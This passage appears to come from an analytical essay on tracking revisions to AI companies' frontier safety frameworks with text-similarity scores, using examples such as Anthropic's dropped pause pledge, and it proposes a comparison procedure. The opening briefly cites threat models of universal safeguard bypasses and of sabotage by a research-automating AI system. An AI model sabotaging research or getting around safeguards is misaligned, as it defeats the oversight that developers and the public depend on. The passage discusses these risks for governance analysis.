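Anthropic argued that the standard didn't need to cover them. For chemical and biological weapons, it worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought this was more likely to happen if somebody found a universal way around the safeguards than if an employee stole the weights. For models that automate research, it worried mainly about sabotage by the AI system itself. Judging this argument requires some knowledge of the threats, which a word count doesn't provide.

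If the document has around 9,000 words, the cosine similarity between the two versions should be above 0.999. Part of the small drop from 1 would come from the changelog at the back, where Anthropic's explanation of the amendment has nearly 120 words, compared with about 95 in the amended footnote. A score for the whole file could therefore reflect the explanation more than the amendment, and a document whose developer explained nothing would score as more similar.

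DeepMind made a similarly small edit to a threshold for models that speed up AI research. According to Zhu, version 2.0 referred to progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". Version 3.0 changed this to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Although DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions, readers can no longer tell how much acceleration would be enough or which years to compare it with.

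DeepMind also changed the start of the definition from "Can or has been used" to "Has been used". On a plain reading, a model that could accelerate research but had not yet done so met the old definition but doesn't meet the new one.

Because Zhu quotes both versions of the definition, we can calculate their similarity instead of predicting it:

| How the program treats the definition | Cosine |
|---|---|
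| Keeps every word and number | 0.85 |
| Drops "e.g.", "2x" and "2020-2024" | 0.92 |

The second row shows what would happen if a program kept only dictionary words, as some researchers do with annual reports. The program would discard "2x" before comparing the texts, so deleting it from the framework could not affect the score. That rule makes sense for 10-Ks, where figures change every year, but in a safety framework a number may be the most important part of a promise.

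A cosine of 0.85 would stand out if a researcher scored the definition alone, but the same edit would barely change the score for the whole framework, which contains thousands of other words.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, had already looked at how commitments changed at xAI and DeepMind. They mainly scored the twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the scores ranged from 8% to 34%. They also concluded that developers seemed to have weakened some commitments without clear justification, and that outsiders can't easily distinguish this from reasonable adaptation without a changelog.

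In one of Zhu's examples, DeepMind had promised that it "will" update its safety case, the argument that a model is safe enough, through adversarial testing, but later wrote that it "may" do so "if deemed necessary". It also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". Changing the names would lower a similarity score slightly more than changing "will" to "may", because it involves more words.

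Until June 2026, xAI's condition for deploying a model was a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, a benchmark of whether models lie. It then replaced this with a general test of whether each risk is "acceptable". An outsider with access to the model could have checked the old condition, but only xAI can decide whether it has met the new one. A program that ignored numbers and proper nouns would not detect the removal of "1 out of 2" and "MASK".

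### A rewrite that removed the pause pledge

When a developer rewrites the whole document, as Anthropic did in moving from version 2.2 to 3.0, the similarity score would be low, but it could not show which of the many changes mattered.

In version 2.2 of its scaling policy, Anthropic promised that if a model needed the ASL-3 security standard, it would pause training until the standard was in place. It also promised to delete the weights of a trained model if it could not otherwise reduce the risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) contains neither promise. Instead, Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot follow the industry recommendations alone.

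Anthropic's main reason is that the total risk depends on every developer. If one stopped to improve its safeguards while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

It still promises to delay development in two situations, both of which concern a model that could dramatically accelerate research:

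- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. This promise ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If all competitors with such models can make strong arguments for their safety, Anthropic will delay until it at least matches their efforts to reduce risk.

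A search for "pause" might not reveal that Anthropic removed the pledge, because "paused" still appears in its explanation of why stopping alone could make the world less safe. The new promises use "delay" instead, so a reader can't judge them by the absence of "pause" either.

How much Anthropic gave up depends partly on another footnote. In version 2.2, it had reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. A reader who had noticed this would see version 3.0 as making an existing condition much broader and more prominent, rather than as completely reversing an unconditional pledge to pause.

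Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, come closer to the second view. They work at GovAI, an AI governance research organization, but were giving their own opinions. At first they disliked the revision, mainly because they thought dropping the pledge made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause invites public criticism, and they doubted that publishing a report admitting high risk would do the same.

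They became more positive after a closer look. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. Anthropic had kept its existing safeguards and added regular Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals.

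Williams and Freund still had serious reservations because Anthropic largely evaluates its own work under the new policy, and other companies might use the revision as an excuse to weaken their frameworks without adding anything in return. They concluded that whether the revision does more good than harm will depend on how Anthropic carries it out and how other developers respond.

Their assessment doesn't contradict Zhu's count of 56 commitments that were weakened, removed or relocated and 4 that were strengthened, because Zhu measured whether each old promise still bound Anthropic as tightly, while they asked whether the whole policy was better. Neither figure includes the 26 commitments that Anthropic added, and counting can't show whether the new reports make up for the lost pledge.

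The cosine similarity between versions 2.2 and 3.0, computed on plain word counts, will probably be between 0.8 and 0.95. Anthropic dropped terms it had used often, such as "Capability Report", and introduced "Risk Report" and "industry-wide", but the two versions share their subject and common words. Jaccard similarity should be much lower. Anthropic reprinted the old changelog entries almost word for word at the end of the new version, which will raise both scores.

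By contrast, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) repeats nearly all of version 3.0, so the cosine similarity between the two should be above 0.99. But Anthropic rewrote its threshold for automated research. A model can now meet it by being able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, even if AI progress has not sped up. A researcher who used the score to decide which revisions to read would choose version 3.0 and miss the new threshold in version 3.1.

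### Text that developers add, move or replace

Meta's revision of April 2026 mostly added to its framework. Zhu found 81 material changes, of which 57 were new commitments. The effect on the cosine depends on which words the new text uses. Suppose a developer adds a second half to its framework, and the word counts of the two halves give vectors of equal length with a cosine of c between them. The similarity of the old framework to the new one is then

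√((1 + c) / 2)

The result is 0.95 if c is 0.8 and 0.99 if c is 0.95, even though the framework has roughly doubled in length. A low score for Meta would therefore mainly show that it had introduced new subjects. The stickiness measure used for 10-Ks would reflect the growth better, since new sentences would usually lower the share of repeated text.

Neither measure would pick out Meta's most important change. In version 1.1, Meta promised not to release a model that could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe. Under version 2, it can release such a model if safeguards reduce the risk to a moderate level or lower. The changelog is more useful here than any score, because Meta lists the old rule there as "Do not release" and the new one as "Deploy with mitigations".

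A similarity score also can't show whether a developer dropped a commitment or moved it to another document. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy included plans for security audits, with independent checks of the company's risk assessment, an audit of a sample of its controls and periodic tests by well-known outside experts. Version 3.0 has no equivalent passage. Zhu found a shorter commitment in Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which states that the company's security controls "are regularly tested and independently reviewed".

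A comparison of versions 2.2 and 3.0 alone would show the audit plans as deleted. Adding the compliance document might not help much, because Anthropic described the audits there in different words and far less detail. Zhu first coded the commitment as "removed" and changed the code to "relocated" only after all three repeat runs had connected the commitment to the compliance document. Someone who cares most about the audits by outside experts might reasonably still call the commitment weakened.

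Zhu found eight relocations across the 12 pairs, and developers had not fully disclosed six of them.

Replacing a file under the same version label is even easier to miss, because a program that fetches one document per version would never compare the two files. Meta did this in March 2025, when it deleted the words "most advanced" and "match or" from the sentence that set the scope of its framework. Models that only match the best existing ones no longer seem to fall within it. Meta also changed the condition for withholding a model from one about "a catastrophic outcome" to one about "a threat scenario". Even if someone compared the files, their cosine similarity would be almost exactly 1, because these edits affect only a few words.

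Some harmless replacements would lower the score more, such as OpenAI's removal of a duplicated passage. Microsoft replaced a file in which "low or" had become "lor" and "threshold" had become "thresh". A program would count the corrected words as new vocabulary, although Microsoft had changed none of its commitments.

### A procedure for comparing versions

A score can still help a researcher find where to look, as long as somebody then reads the text. The following procedure uses a similarity score for the first task only:

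1. **Save the files.** Download each framework and its companion documents regularly, whether or not the version number has changed. A program can calculate a hash for each file, a short code that will almost certainly differ if anything in the file does. This would have caught Meta's replacement.
2. **Prepare the text.** Remove changelogs, tables of contents and page headings, but keep footnotes, numbers and words such as "may" and "not".
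3. **Score each passage.** Match every passage in the old version to the most similar one in the new version or its companion documents. A poor match suggests that the developer has removed, moved or heavily rewritten the passage. Then do the same from new to old to find additions.
4. **Read a redline.** Make one if the developer hasn't published it, and read every change, including those in passages with high scores.
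5. **Judge the direction.** Have at least two people decide independently whether each change is material, and whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment.

Scoring each passage separately makes small changes much easier to see. When a drafter replaces "will" with "may" in a sentence of 25 different words, the cosine for that sentence is 24/25, or 0.96, while the score for the whole framework hardly moves. But replacing "big" with "large" in the same sentence would also give 0.96. A researcher can use the scores to decide which passages to read first, but should not ignore every passage that scores above a cut-off.

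A deleted promise may be the most important change in a framework revision. A measure that only searches the old text for matches to the new text, as simBERT does, would miss the deletion, so the matching has to run in both directions.

A redline shows the exact wording, but readers still have to interpret it. Zhu divided Anthropic's redline for version 3.1 into 15 edits. Six were editorial, such as the new date, and the other nine produced five material changes. Anthropic's two written summaries did not fully identify two of the five. The redline marked both, but neither it nor the summaries stated whether the commitments had become stronger or weaker.

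The coders could use Zhu's definition of a material change, but they should record mixed changes separately instead of counting them as weakened. Hiding which version is newer would also help. A coder would see the two passages in random order and decide which binds the developer more tightly, so a coder who expects developers to weaken their promises would be less likely to bias the result. This won't always work, since some passages mention dates or well-known models.

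When the coders disagree, they should publish both judgments along with the two passages. The disagreement may come from the text itself, as it does with Anthropic's pause pledge and its escape clause. Coders should read the developer's explanation of the changes last, because reading it first may lead them to overlook changes it leaves out.

Zhu's 12 pairs averaged 59 commitments each, counting additions. At five minutes per commitment, one coder could manage a typical pair in about five hours. A small revision like version 3.1 would take less time, because the redline shows the few passages that changed.

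A redline is of little use for a complete rewrite because it marks nearly everything. The coders would have to list the commitments in the old version and search for each one in the new documents, as Zhu did for version 3.0. Passage scores can help them find likely matches, but someone still has to decide whether a promise to "delay" development while Anthropic is in the lead is the successor to a promise to "pause" training until the safeguards are ready.
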